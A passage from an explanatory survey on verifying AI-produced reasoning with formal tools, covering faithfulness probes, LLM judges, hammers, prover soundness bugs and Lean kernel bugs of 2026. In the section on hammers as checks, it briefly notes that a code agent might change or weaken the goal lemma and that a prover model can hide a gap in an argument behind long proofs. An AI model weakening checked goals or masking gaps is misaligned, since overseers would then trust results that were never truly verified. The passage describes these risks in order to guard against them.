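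*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) does something similar for mathematics in Lean. Because there is no reference formula, a language model writes probes like SIV's from its own reading of the English statement. The model translates the probes into Lean, and automatic proof search tests them against the candidate formula, with 30 seconds for each. To target common errors, the system also makes flawed versions of the English statement, for example by dropping a condition, and has the model write probes that distinguish the original from the flawed version.

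One of their examples is the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A faithful formula means that some point x in the set has a value f(x) at least as large as f(y) for every y. If the translator swaps the quantifiers, the formula means that for every y there is some x with f(x) at least as large as f(y), which is trivially true because x can be y itself. Lean would accept a proof of either formula.

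On a benchmark of about 2,000 statements, many with deliberate errors, the probes caught 89.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 3% of the faithful formulas. At the same false-alarm rate, a model acting as judge caught 63.3% and back-translation caught 58.9%. On 384 translations written by a model, the probes' verdicts agreed with experts almost as well as the experts agreed with each other. Most of the false alarms on these translations occurred because the proof search was inconclusive.

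The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. Mohammad and Sheikh count a formula as faithful if Lean's library can prove it equivalent to an accepted version. But any two theorems that the library can prove are equivalent in this sense, so the trivial version of the maximum theorem would count as faithful. The probes can distinguish the trivial version from the right one only because a 30-second search often can't prove a probe without help from the right statement. Everyday premises, such as "every paper has a reviewer", mostly avoid this problem because no library can prove them. Mohammad and Sheikh also prove that a formula is equivalent to the original statement if both give the same results on all the probes, but the proof assumes that the probes include a correct formal version, which would make the method unnecessary.

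Probes can miss real errors too. One English statement was a fact about groups: if a structure-preserving map sends only the identity to the identity, it never sends two elements to the same place. The translator wrote it for monoids, which are like groups except that elements need not have inverses. No probe detected the change. It makes the statement false, though Mohammad and Sheikh describe it as a difference of convention. For example, the map that adds the two numbers in a pair of natural numbers sends only (0, 0) to 0, but it sends both (1, 2) and (2, 1) to 3. Mohammad and Sheikh recommend using the method to decide which formulas experts should look at first, not to replace the experts.

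### Judges, agreement and shared mistakes

The simplest check is to ask a language model whether the formula matches the sentence. Clark and Katz tried three small models as judges. The best of them, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 80% of the correct ProofWriter formulas and rejected 98% of the damaged ones. On the longer sentences of LongFaithCheck, it accepted 99% of the correct formulas but also half of the damaged ones.

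Larger judges do better, but they still reject some correct translations and accept some wrong ones. In the test on university mathematics, most of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 that GPT-5.2 rejected were correct. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checks for faithfulness. Lean users soon found serious errors, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) recount in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. One user looked at a book for which Meta reported translating 56% of the target statements, and could not find any accurate translations.

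Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In Clark and Katz's test on ProofWriter, Qwen2.5-7B rejected 97.8% of the damaged formulas, and the other two judges rejected 53.9% and 41.9%. A majority vote rejected 61%, far fewer than Qwen2.5-7B alone. It would have rejected about 72% if the judges' mistakes were independent, but the two weaker judges tended to accept the same bad formulas.

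Shared mistakes also limit a related method, which translates the same sentence several times and uses a solver to test whether the formulas agree. Suppose a model mistranslates 10% of sentences. If its mistakes were independent, two attempts would give the same wrong formula at most 1% of the time. But if it misreads half of those sentences the same way every time, 5% of all sentences will get matching wrong formulas, however many attempts it makes. Using models from different companies may help, but they learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes.

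Disagreement between translations is still informative. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes VERIMED, a system that treats persistent disagreement between formalizations as a sign that the sentence has several plausible readings. *SymDiag* compares a formal translation of each reasoning step with a separate critical restatement and flags steps where the two conflict, which helps it tell a mistake in the model's reasoning from a mistake in translation. But two different formulas may both be faithful, as *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out, so a checker that discards every sentence with conflicting translations will lose some that were translated faithfully.

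Amazon also uses agreement between translations in Automated Reasoning checks, a commercial service that tests a chatbot's statements against written policies. According to *VERAFI* (2025), the service uses a language model to turn a policy into rules for an SMT solver, with each rule stated both formally and in ordinary language. Requiring more translations to agree lets fewer mistakes through but leaves more statements without a verdict.

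### Is faithful translation beyond any algorithm?

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. Their main practical example is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI published as a paper and as a Lean proof. In one lemma, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean result uses five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean proof differ in both the bound and the argument for it.

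Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean proof establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong. They object to treating the Lean proof as a check of the written argument.

In one test, researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The proof wrongly factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who looked only at Lean's result would learn that the theorem is true, but not that the original proof was wrong. A system that checks model reasoning can miss errors in the same way if the translator corrects the steps it is supposed to translate.

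Matching the two proofs step by step can reduce this risk. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) describes Pistis, a system that links each step of a written proof from Euclid's *Elements* to steps in the Lean proof. Its developers aim for proofs that are more faithful than earlier ones, not perfectly faithful.

The impossibility theorem concerns definitions that may fail to define anything. Suppose a textbook gives a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients, and defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It defines r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if there is no such n, r doesn't exist. Bastounis and colleagues hold that the statement has a faithful translation only if r exists.

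No program can decide this for every polynomial, for the following reasons:

1. For any computer program, there is a polynomial p such that p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. This follows from work on Hilbert's tenth problem.
2. For that polynomial, the textbook's n exists exactly when there is some input on which the program never halts.
3. No method can always decide whether a program has such an input. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem, and so tell whether any program halts on a given input, would fail in some cases.

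Definitions with more layers of "for all" and "there exists" give still harder problems, with no upper limit on the difficulty. Bastounis and colleagues mean this when they call faithful translation harder than any computational problem.

Trying different translations until Lean accepts one doesn't solve the problem, because Lean can accept a wrong one. Lean's library defines the smallest element of an empty set of natural numbers as 0. If no suitable n exists, a careless translation sets n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

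The theorem assumes that the translator always gives either a faithful translation or a correct statement that none exists. It doesn't rule out a translator that sometimes abstains and is right whenever it answers. Such a translator would have to abstain on infinitely many of these definitions, because otherwise someone could add the missing answers by hand and get a program that decides every case. Bastounis and colleagues also conclude that a translator will have to leave many cases undecided. But definitions like these are rare in ordinary arguments, and FOL-Proof abstains far more often for mundane reasons, such as a construction its rules don't cover.

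Their notion of faithfulness is also open to dispute. In 1905 the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed that a sentence about "the" so-and-so includes the claim that there is one. The textbook's statement would then mean "there is a smallest such n, and the identity holds for r". A translator can write that formula without knowing whether n exists. If n doesn't exist, the formula is false but still a faithful translation. It is hard to tell whether the statement is true, but that is a separate question from what it means. Similarly, a translator can correctly translate the premise that every corresponding author belongs to Ada's lab without knowing anything about the lab.

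The theorem doesn't cover ambiguity like that in "Every student read a book" either. Both readings are clear, and the only question is which one the author meant. A program may be unable to tell from the text, but it can ask the author.

### What people can check

However long a proof is, a person who wants to know whether its conclusion follows needs to check only the formulas for the premises and the conclusion, along with any definitions they use. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but the theorem itself takes one or two. Amrollahi and colleagues note that a mathematician can compare a single formal theorem with its informal version. They consider such a comparison impractical for large bodies of law, where the formulas use close to 200 predicates.

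Experts make mistakes even when translating short statements. ProofNet, a collection of university mathematics in Lean, included a statement about vector spaces that was supposed to cover both the real and the complex numbers. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) reports that other experts later judged the official formal version unfaithful and corrected it. The intended meaning depended partly on context outside the statement, so a reviewer who compared only the sentence and the formula could easily have missed the error.

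People who can't read logic can help too, if they are asked to judge situations instead of formulas. VERIMED uses the solver to find a case in which two formalizations of a requirement give different results, then uses it to clarify the wording. For "Every student read a book", the case could be a class in which Ada and Bo each read one book, a different one. If the sentence's writer agrees that it is true of that class, the checker can discard the reading in which everyone read the same book. This works only if at least one of the translations has the intended meaning.

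## What do hammers add when models can write formal proofs themselves?

A hammer sends a goal from a proof assistant to external provers and rebuilds any proof they find so that the assistant's kernel accepts it. The best-known hammers are Sledgehammer for Isabelle and CoqHammer for Rocq. People developed hammers to spare themselves tedious steps, and later gave language models access to them. The strongest models now depend on hammers much less, since they can write very long formal proofs themselves, such as Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But in comparisons that used models from 2025, the models still finished more proofs with a hammer, and in one comparison the hammer also lowered costs.

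### How a hammer works

*Sledgehammering Without ATPs* describes the five steps that Sledgehammer goes through. Take a small goal about lists, where rev reverses a list and @ joins two lists:

rev(rev(xs) @ ys) = rev(ys) @ xs

1. **Premise selection.** Isabelle's libraries contain far more facts than a prover can handle, so Sledgehammer picks perhaps 1,024 that look relevant, such as facts about rev and @.
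2. **Translation.** It converts these facts and the negated goal into the logic of each prover.
3. **Proof search.** It runs several provers in parallel, such as E, Vampire and the SMT solver cvc5. Suppose E finds a proof that uses three facts: rev(xs @ ys) = rev(ys) @ rev(xs), rev(rev(xs)) = xs, and the associativity of @.
4. **Minimization.** Sledgehammer runs the prover again with fewer facts and finds that it doesn't need associativity.
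5. **Reconstruction.** It discards E's proof and tries Isabelle's own proof methods with the two remaining facts. The method simp rewrites the left side to rev(ys) @ rev(rev(xs)) and then to rev(ys) @ xs. The kernel checks this, and the user gets a one-line proof.

The external provers are useful mainly because they can find the few relevant facts among hundreds, which Isabelle's own methods can't do well. In a test with two seconds per goal, Isabelle's auto method proved 28.5% of goals when given 8 selected facts, but only 7.9% when given 64.

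A hammer can fail just because it selected the wrong facts. Fang, Sun and Xiong (2025), in *Proof Strategy Extraction from LLMs for Enhancing Symbolic Provers*, give the example of proving that an interval is not empty if it contains a number. The contrapositive of this statement was already available, but CoqHammer didn't select it and found no proof. When they added the same fact in a different form, CoqHammer selected it and succeeded.

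Newer hammers use language models to select the facts relevant to a goal. LeanHammer (Zhu, Clune and colleagues, 2025, *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*) uses a small model to turn the goal and each available fact into vectors, then picks the facts whose vectors are most similar to the goal's. On average, the top 32 included 73% of the facts used in the human proof.

### Why a wrong translation doesn't create a false theorem

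Proof assistants use richer logics than first-order provers do. In a proof assistant, formulas can quantify over functions, and every object has a type, such as "number" or "list of numbers". A hammer has to express both features in the prover's simpler logic.

To handle functions, a hammer can treat them as ordinary objects and add a symbol app, where app(f, x) means the result of applying f to x. He, Zhang and Gupta (2026), in *crush*, give an example with patterns of four bits. An operation called run takes a function and an input, and applies the function to the input. The goal is to show that running one particular function, here named c, on an input *a* gives the bitwise "and" of *a* and a fixed pattern *m*. The hammer, also called crush, produces formulas like these:

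| Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|
| run applies its function to its input. | ∀f∀x run(f, x) = app(f, x) |
| The definition of c | ∀y app(c, y) = nand(nand(y, m), nand(y, m)) |
| The negated goal | run(c, a) ≠ and(a, m) |

The first two formulas give run(c, a) = nand(nand(a, m), nand(a, m)). This equals and(a, m), which contradicts the negated goal. He et al. proved in Lean that this treatment of functions is sound for the part of Lean's logic that it covers.

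Simplifying types is more dangerous. Isabelle's type unit has only one value, which we can call u, so its library includes the fact that every x of type unit equals u. If a translation drops the types, this fact becomes ∀x x = u (everything equals u), and a prover can derive 0 = 1. Adding a type condition to every variable prevents this but makes the formulas much longer. He and colleagues note that CoqHammer omits some of these conditions, so its translation can be unsound.

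*Lean-auto* (Qian, Clune and colleagues, 2025) uses a different approach, called monomorphization, which replaces each general fact with versions for the particular types in the problem. For example, a general function on lists becomes a separate function for lists of numbers. The main translation is sound, but the tool can fail to find a proof that needs a version it didn't generate.

Suppose a hammer with the careless translation tries to prove 0 = 1. The prover soon reports a "proof" that uses the fact about unit. Reconstruction fails because inside Isabelle that fact applies only to objects of type unit. A bug in the prover has the same effect, since the kernel checks only the rebuilt proof. The user loses some time, and perhaps a genuine proof the prover might have found later, but Isabelle does not accept the false theorem unless its kernel is faulty.

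This protection disappears if the user skips reconstruction. Lean-auto accepts some provers' results on trust and displays a warning, and crush has a similar option. On 754 test goals, crush proved 709 when it accepted the solver's results unchecked and 693 when it had to produce kernel-checked proofs, so requiring checked proofs lost only about 2% of the goals.

Some hammers rebuild the external proof step by step instead of keeping only its list of facts. In crush, this method produced 241 checked proofs on its own, while the other 452 depended on searching again inside Lean with the facts the solver had used. When the step-by-step method failed, it was nearly always because cvc5 couldn't write out its proof in the required format.

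### How many goals hammers prove

The table includes a test of Sledgehammer on theorems about the verified operating system seL4, from *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026). Duper is a superposition prover from 2024 that runs inside Lean.

| Hammer | Goals | Provers and time limit | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sledgehammer | 5,000 goals from Isabelle's libraries | Default mix, 30 seconds | 72.1% |
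| Sledgehammer | About 2,800 seL4 theorems | Mix including E, Vampire and Z3, up to 2 hours | 40.3% |
| CoqHammer | 2,394 Rocq theorems, many about software | Default mix, 20 seconds | 36.8% |
| Lean-auto, given the human proof's facts | About 149,000 theorems from Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library | Duper, 10 seconds | 36.6% |
| LeanHammer | 500 Mathlib theorems | Zipperposition, 10 seconds per call | 33.3% |
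| LeanHammer, given the human proof's facts | The same 500 | The same | 43.0% |
| crush | 754 goals, mostly from software verification | cvc5, 5 seconds per call | 91.9% |

These rates mostly reflect the difficulty of the goals, so they can't be used to rank the hammers. Sledgehammer, for example, scored 72% on one set and 40% on another. The two LeanHammer results show the effect of premise selection more clearly, because only the choice of facts differs. Even with ideal facts, LeanHammer failed on more than half the theorems. Some needed induction or arithmetic, which its provers don't support well, and others used features of Lean that its translation can't express. Reconstruction rarely caused a failure.

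Successful calls are usually fast. Half of Sledgehammer's successes on the 5,000 goals took less than 0.7 seconds, and 95% took less than 2.4 seconds.

Hammers also compete with the proof assistants' own automation. Lean's built-in tactic grind proved 641 of the 754 goals in the crush test, while Duper on its own proved 413. On the goals that grind and crush both proved, grind was faster on average in all four sets. Crush proved 61 goals that grind missed, and grind proved 9 that crush missed.

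### Closing the gaps in a model's proof

Two early systems for Isabelle let models use hammers in different ways. According to a summary in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive, Thor (2022) lets the model call the hammer like any other proof step, while Draft, Sketch, and Prove (2023) uses it to fill in a sketch that a model has written. For example, a model might sketch a proof that n² + n is even for every natural number n:

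| Claim in the sketch | What the hammer must prove |
|---|---|
| n² + n = n(n + 1) | The equation |
| n is even or n + 1 is even. | The claim about consecutive numbers |
| So n² + n is even. | That this follows from the two claims above |

If the model had written n² + n = n(n + 2), the hammer could not have proved it, because the equation is false for n = 1. The hammer's failure alone wouldn't show that the equation is false, since hammers also fail on many true claims. Isabelle therefore has separate tools, Nitpick and QuickCheck, that look for counterexamples. He, Li and colleagues used them to discard hopeless steps during a proof search. For one theorem about machine arithmetic, their model proposed 8,445 steps. Nearly half led to situations the search had already reached, and the tools found counterexamples for about half of the rest.

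Even if the hammer fills every gap in the sketch, the model's reasons may be bad. The hammer might prove the last line directly from a library fact about even numbers, without using the first two lines. The checker can prevent this by giving the hammer only the facts that each step cites.

*StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) checks informal proofs one sentence at a time. A language model translates each sentence into a small Isabelle proof, which Isabelle checks together with the earlier ones. If a sentence fails, the system can translate it again without redoing the rest, or the user can assume it for now and continue. With Llama 3 8B, a small model, as the translator, StepProof verified 6.1% of the solutions to a set of grade-school problems in a single attempt. Translating whole solutions at once verified 5.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Allowing up to ten retries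 for each failed step raised StepProof's rate to 27.9%. The solutions in this set are meant to be correct, so nearly all the remaining failures were false alarms, most of them probably caused by the translator's weakness.

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses language models in place of a hammer. GPT-4o writes a Lean statement that would justify each step of a solution. For a step that transforms an inequality, for example, the old inequality is the premise and the new one is the conclusion. A model trained to write Lean proofs then tries to prove the statement. Each step gets one of four results:

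- it needs no verification
- GPT-4o could not formalize it
- Lean accepted a proof
- the prover model found no proof

The prover models proved more than 80% of the statements with a limited number of attempts. Lean checks these proofs, so they are as trustworthy as a hammer's. But Safe doesn't treat a missing proof as a refutation, because the statement may be wrong or the prover model too weak. A small neural network turns the sequence of results into a score, which Safe combines with another model's score to choose between several solutions. Safe therefore outputs a ranking of answers, and the top answer may still contain unproved steps.

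### What models gain from a hammer

Two studies measured the same model with and without a hammer:

| Model | Test | Without hammer | With hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as an agent that repairs its proofs | 2,394 Rocq theorems | 47.1% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2, with search and retrieved examples | 200 seL4 theorems | 33.0% | 52.0% |

In the Rocq test, Fang and colleagues had the agent try CoqHammer before writing a proof itself. This cut the agent's token use by 23%, since CoqHammer had already proved many of the easier goals. They add that a hammer can run on a personal computer, which matters to companies that can't send confidential code to an outside model.

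A hammer can also make the effort needed for a proof more predictable. *Planning to Hammer* (Zhang, Di and colleagues, 2026) presents Quarry, which asks a model for several ways to split a Rocq theorem into lemmas. Quarry checks that the lemmas would imply the theorem and estimates how hard they would be for CoqHammer to prove. It tries the most promising plan first, and splits a lemma further if CoqHammer can't prove it. With ten minutes per theorem, Quarry proved 55%, 52% and 16% of the theorems in three test sets, 7 to 13 percentage points more than the strongest competing system.

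One example is a theorem about when removing a vertex from a graph leaves its maximum degree unchanged. CoqHammer could not prove it, and GPT-5.2 failed in all eight attempts. Every attempt had the right plan, to show that the new maximum is at most *n* and at least *n*, but they cited lemmas that don't exist, left gaps or contained type errors. Quarry proved the theorem by dividing it into 12 smaller goals. However, GPT-5.2 had to write each proof in one go, and an agent that could read Rocq's error messages would probably have done better.

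Hammers are also used in much larger projects. In *Formal Proof with AI*, Kaliszyk (2026) describes how AI agents turned a topology textbook into 78,277 lines of Isabelle in 19 active days. The recommended method is to write a skeleton with a gap at every nontrivial step, run Sledgehammer on the gaps in bulk, and split the goals it can't prove. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2 wrote the skeleton and Claude Opus 4.6 then reduced the number of gaps from 51 to zero. The project shows that hammers can be used in work of this size, but it doesn't show how much longer the work would have taken without one.

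Poor coordination between the model and the hammer can reduce these savings. In *Towards Automating Blockchain Consensus Verification with IsabeLLM* (2026), the model kept returning to an incorrect step that the system had already replaced, so Sledgehammer had to work on it again. Calls in quick succession also used a lot of memory.

### The case that hammers have become marginal

The models in these comparisons are well behind the best models of late 2026. Stronger models make fewer of the local mistakes that a hammer avoids, so the gains from using a hammer have probably shrunk. Kearns and Roth (2026), in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, write that AI tools can now produce rigorous proofs from high-level sketches. Draft, Sketch, and Prove used a hammer to fill in such sketches.

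Recent work on proof agents also emphasizes methods other than hammers. *ProofCoder* (2026) reports the best results so far on several difficult Rocq benchmarks and attributes them to continuous reasoning and the way its agent revises failed proofs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) classes hammers as "classic symbolic automation", at the opposite end of the field from agents built around a model.

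Even small models can learn to prove many theorems without a hammer. He, Li and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on seL4 proofs. It proved about 60% of theorems without Sledgehammer, while Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3%. One of the model's proofs had 29 steps and never called the hammer. The hammer was still useful, since the full system reached 77.6% with Sledgehammer as a last resort.

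He, Li and colleagues also report that Sledgehammer closed none of the goals left over from 241 failed proofs. This is weaker evidence against hammers than it seems, because a theorem counted as failed only if Sledgehammer had failed on it too.

Other symbolic tools may also help a model more than a hammer does. In *A Learning Method for Symbolic Systems Using Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 proved 101 of 200 Rocq theorems with access to CoqHammer, and 111, using fewer tokens, when it instead used proof tactics that the researchers had extracted from a language model. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it gives no reason to prefer CoqHammer.

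### Why a weaker prover can be a better check

For finding proofs, then, a hammer now mostly saves money and time. It has a different advantage for checking reasoning that a model has already written, because it returns either a proof of the goal it received or nothing. An agent that can edit files might change the goal, so *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* requires a separate check that the original lemma is still there and that the agent hasn't weakened it.

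A strong prover model can also hide a gap in an argument, for example by writing 500 lines of Lean to justify a step that skips most of the difficulty. A hammer given only the cited facts and a few seconds would usually fail on such a step, which would alert the reader to the gap.

Whether a hammer can prove a step is only a rough guide to whether a person would find it obvious, though. *Sledgehammering Without ATPs* notes that external provers often surprise users with proofs that are far from obvious, and that Sledgehammer sometimes fails on goals that Isabelle's auto can prove without any extra facts. A checker could therefore try the built-in methods and the hammer first, then ask a model to prove whatever remains. It should report which tool proved each step and how long the proof was, so readers can see where the original argument left out the most.

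## What if the prover or the proof checker has a bug?

A hammer rebuilds the external prover's proof inside a proof assistant, so a bug in the prover can't create a false theorem there. MATP, VeriCoT and similar systems skip that step and accept the answer from Vampire or Z3 directly. The superposition calculus is sound, but a bug in a prover that implements it could still make the prover report a proof of something that doesn't follow.

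### How much code has to be right

A mistake in any part of Vampire that contributes to a proof can make the verdict wrong, and Vampire is a large program. It had about 194,000 lines of C++ in 2017, according to *Testing a Saturation-Based Theorem Prover* (Reger, Suda and Voronkov, 2017). It now has around 200 inference rules and, according to Bártek and colleagues, more than 200 options. It also contains other teams' software, including the propositional solvers MiniSat and CaDiCaL and, optionally, Z3. *When Agda met Vampire* (Šinkarovs and Rawson, 2026) points out that Vampire has no kernel or similar safeguard, and advises users to treat its proofs as untrusted. Rawson is one of Vampire's developers.

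A proof assistant's kernel can be much smaller than an automated prover, because it only checks finished proofs and doesn't search for them. Individual programmers have written their own versions of Lean's kernel, including nanoda, in Rust, and lean4lean, in Lean itself (Lean 2026).

However, kernels grow, and each addition is more code that has to be correct. Lean's developers extended theirs with fast arithmetic on large numbers and direct support for nested inductive types, which are data types such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees.

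### Mistakes in a prover

One bug that Reger and colleagues found in Vampire was in Skolemization, the step that replaces "there exists" with invented names. Suppose a premise states that every paper has a reviewer who has a supervisor. Different papers may have reviewers with different supervisors, so the invented name for the supervisor has to depend on the paper. An attempted optimization omitted this dependence and used a single name for all the supervisors. Vampire could then prove that one person supervises a reviewer of every paper, which doesn't follow from the premise.

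The developers had expected the optimization to help Vampire solve more problems, and it did, because it made some problems easier than they should have been. They noticed the mistake only when they inspected a proof for another reason. Two other bugs survived for a similar reason:

| Bug | Effect | Why the developers missed it |
|---|---|---|
| The parser misread the minus sign in −t. | −t became 2t. | Few test problems with such a minus sign had conclusions that didn't follow. |
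| A built-in axiom about absolute values lacked a "not". | The built-in axioms contradicted each other, so Vampire could prove anything. | No test problem with a conclusion that didn't follow used this rare feature. |

An unsound prover still gives the right answer when the conclusion does follow, so tests that contain only valid arguments can't expose the bug. After the second bug in the table, the developers added a check that every proof uses at least one formula from the input. Reger's *Better Proof Output for Vampire* mentions many soundness bugs, some of them in Vampire, that went unnoticed for a long time.

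### How testers find unsound answers

Vampire's developers test it by running random combinations of options on problems from public libraries, about a million runs a day in 2017. Competitions are another test, because they run many systems on the same problems. In the 2016 SMT competition, solvers gave conflicting results 603 times on 73 problems, and the organizers traced the conflicts to three solvers. The annual competition for first-order provers has a period for testing soundness, and its organizers have disqualified several systems as unsound after that period.

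Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs, finds more bugs. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) describes a fuzzer that replaces an operator in a formula with another that fits in the same place, and gives the new formula to two solvers. If one reports a contradiction and the other reports none, at least one is wrong. This exposed many soundness bugs in Z3 and some in CVC4, which earlier tests had suggested was very robust. The fuzzer found 489 bugs in the solvers' default modes alone, though not all affected soundness. *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2020) reports 29 previously unknown critical bugs in seven mature solvers.

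Users of the solvers also find bugs. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* reports one that the company found while testing its own verification software. The bug was in a specialized part of cvc5 that handles the arithmetic behind some cryptographic programs.

These counts don't measure how likely an ordinary verdict is to be wrong, because fuzzers try huge numbers of unusual formulas. Reger and colleagues judged that most provers seem generally correct, although unsoundness was not uncommon. For a short argument without arithmetic, such as the one about Ada, a prover bug is probably a much smaller risk than a bad translation.

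### Checking a prover's steps

A user who doesn't trust the prover can check its proof instead. Many provers write proofs in the TPTP format. In the proof that Ada is a member, one step combines clause 1, the rule about papers, with clause 2, the fact that draft 7 is a paper. It would look roughly like this:

```
cnf(c5, plain, member(author(d)),
    inference(resolution, [status(thm)], [c1, c2])).
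```

The label `thm` means that the new clause follows from the clauses in the last pair of brackets. A checking program can turn this step into a small problem, with c1 and c2 as premises and c5 as the conclusion, and give it to a different prover. Vampire can write out all these problems for a proof. They are usually easy, but the second prover sometimes fails to prove a sound step, and Reger and colleagues note that such false alarms take a lot of time to investigate.

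The format also has no official definitions of the rule names, so a checker can test whether c5 follows from c1 and c2, but not whether the prover applied its "resolution" rule as its developers intended.

Skolemization needs a different kind of check because its result doesn't follow from its premise. For example, it turns "every paper has a reviewer" into "rev(x) reviews x, for every paper x". If Bo reviewed draft 7, the only paper, the original sentence is true. But rev is a new symbol, so an interpretation can make rev(draft 7) Ada, who reviewed nothing. The new clause is then false, so a checker that tested for entailment would reject a correct step. The checker has to test instead that rev is new and depends on everything it should, which is what Vampire's faulty optimization got wrong.

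Other steps in the conversion to clauses also introduce new symbols, for example as short names for long subformulas. The steps that Vampire passes to a propositional or SMT solver are also difficult to check, because a checker has to collect the right premises and run a suitable solver on them.

Disproofs by saturation are even harder to check. To confirm that a set of clauses is saturated, a checker would have to show that every inference Vampire skipped was redundant. Reger and colleagues estimate that skipped inferences typically outnumber the steps in a proof by a few orders of magnitude. A finite countermodel avoids the problem because anyone can check it directly.

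### Sending Vampire's proofs to a kernel

Another way to check a prover's work is to export the whole proof to a small, independent proof checker, so that the user has to trust much less code. *Case Study* (2025) extended Vampire to write proofs for Dedukti, a checker designed to accept proofs from many systems. However, *Hammering Higher Order Set Theory* (2025) used this output and found that some steps in the conversion to clauses had no justification, so a bug in one of them could go unnoticed.

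An export to Lean now covers these steps too. *Lean on Vampire Proofs* (Bodingbauer, Hajdu and colleagues, 2026) turns each step of a Vampire proof into a small Lean theorem. Vampire supplies the values of the variables, such as d for x in the step about draft 7, so Lean doesn't have to search for them. A final theorem joins the steps into a proof of the original conclusion.

For Skolemization, Lean uses the theorem that if every x has a suitable y, some function maps each x to a suitable y. The proof uses such a function as rev. Vampire normally makes its invented functions depend on as few variables as possible, which is hard to reconstruct, so Bodingbauer and colleagues added an option to make them depend on all the variables that could matter. For AVATAR, Vampire's method of splitting clauses, Lean runs a propositional solver again and checks that solver's proof.

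The export of Vampire's proofs to Lean was tested on problems from the TPTP library. Vampire had roughly 5 to 10 seconds to find each proof, and Lean had 300 seconds to check it.

| Problems | Proofs found by Vampire | Accepted by Lean | Lean ran out of time | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already in clauses | 3,860 | 3,785 (98%) | 53 | 22 |
| In ordinary formulas | 3,897 | 3,296 (85%) | 482 | 119 |

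The second row is more relevant here because language models translate arguments into ordinary formulas. Most of the failures in that row were timeouts on large files. Bodingbauer and colleagues attribute the rest to steps that Lean couldn't rebuild, rules they don't yet support, and ordinary programming errors. They report no invalid proof by Vampire. Lean accepted 91% of all the proofs, so at least that share were valid. A checker of model reasoning should report the others as "proved, but not independently checked" rather than reject the arguments, because a Lean timeout doesn't show that an argument is flawed.

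Šinkarovs and Rawson simplified the reconstruction by restricting the problems. From the proof assistant Agda, they send Vampire only goals in which every premise is a simple fact or has the form "if these simple conditions hold, so does this simple conclusion". The argument about Ada fits this pattern. When Vampire finds a proof, their program can nearly always translate it into one that Agda accepts. In one project, it automatically produced proofs that had taken Agda specialists two full days.

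SMT solvers can export proofs too. For example, cvc5 exports them for crush, a hammer for Lean, but it can't write every kind of proof step in the required form.

### Proving the prover correct

If a prover has been proved correct, there is no need to check each of its proofs. In 2019 Anders Schlichtkrull, Jasmin Blanchette and Dmitriy Traytel used Isabelle to prove a first-order prover correct, and Isabelle then turned it into a working program. The program uses ordered resolution without superposition's special rules for equality, and lacks the elaborate data structures of the leading provers, so it is much slower.

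Vampire is fast largely because of those data structures. Bártek and colleagues describe special indexes for finding the clauses that can take part in an inference, and code for comparing terms quickly that Vampire specializes as it runs. Verifying all of this would be a large project, and every later improvement would need a new correctness proof. Verifying a checker takes much less work because the checker only has to handle finished proofs, and developers can still change the prover freely. The drawbacks are that writing and checking each proof takes time, and that the checker may be unable to process some valid proofs.

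### The Lean kernel faults of July 2026

Kernels have bugs too, and language models have become good at finding them. On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers released a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one, but only if a malicious program was running in the same process, which is possible because Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean reads them. Such programs could already make Lean accept bad proofs in cruder ways. The bug didn't affect comparator, a tool that exports the finished proof and checks it separately, which Lean's developers recommend for proofs from sources that may be dishonest.

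A more serious case began three days later, when Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's file had no visible gaps and Lean accepted it, but it relied on a bug in the kernel's support for nested inductive types.

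On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a plainly false statement and reported it. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour and released a corrected version the same day. Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, then wrote a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. De Moura describes the bug as a missing check in the program rather than a flaw in the theory behind Lean.

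The other checkers gave mixed results:

- Comparator was vulnerable, according to Lean's release note, since it relied on the same official kernel.
- Lean4lean had the same bug because its developers had copied the official kernel's approach to this kind of definition.
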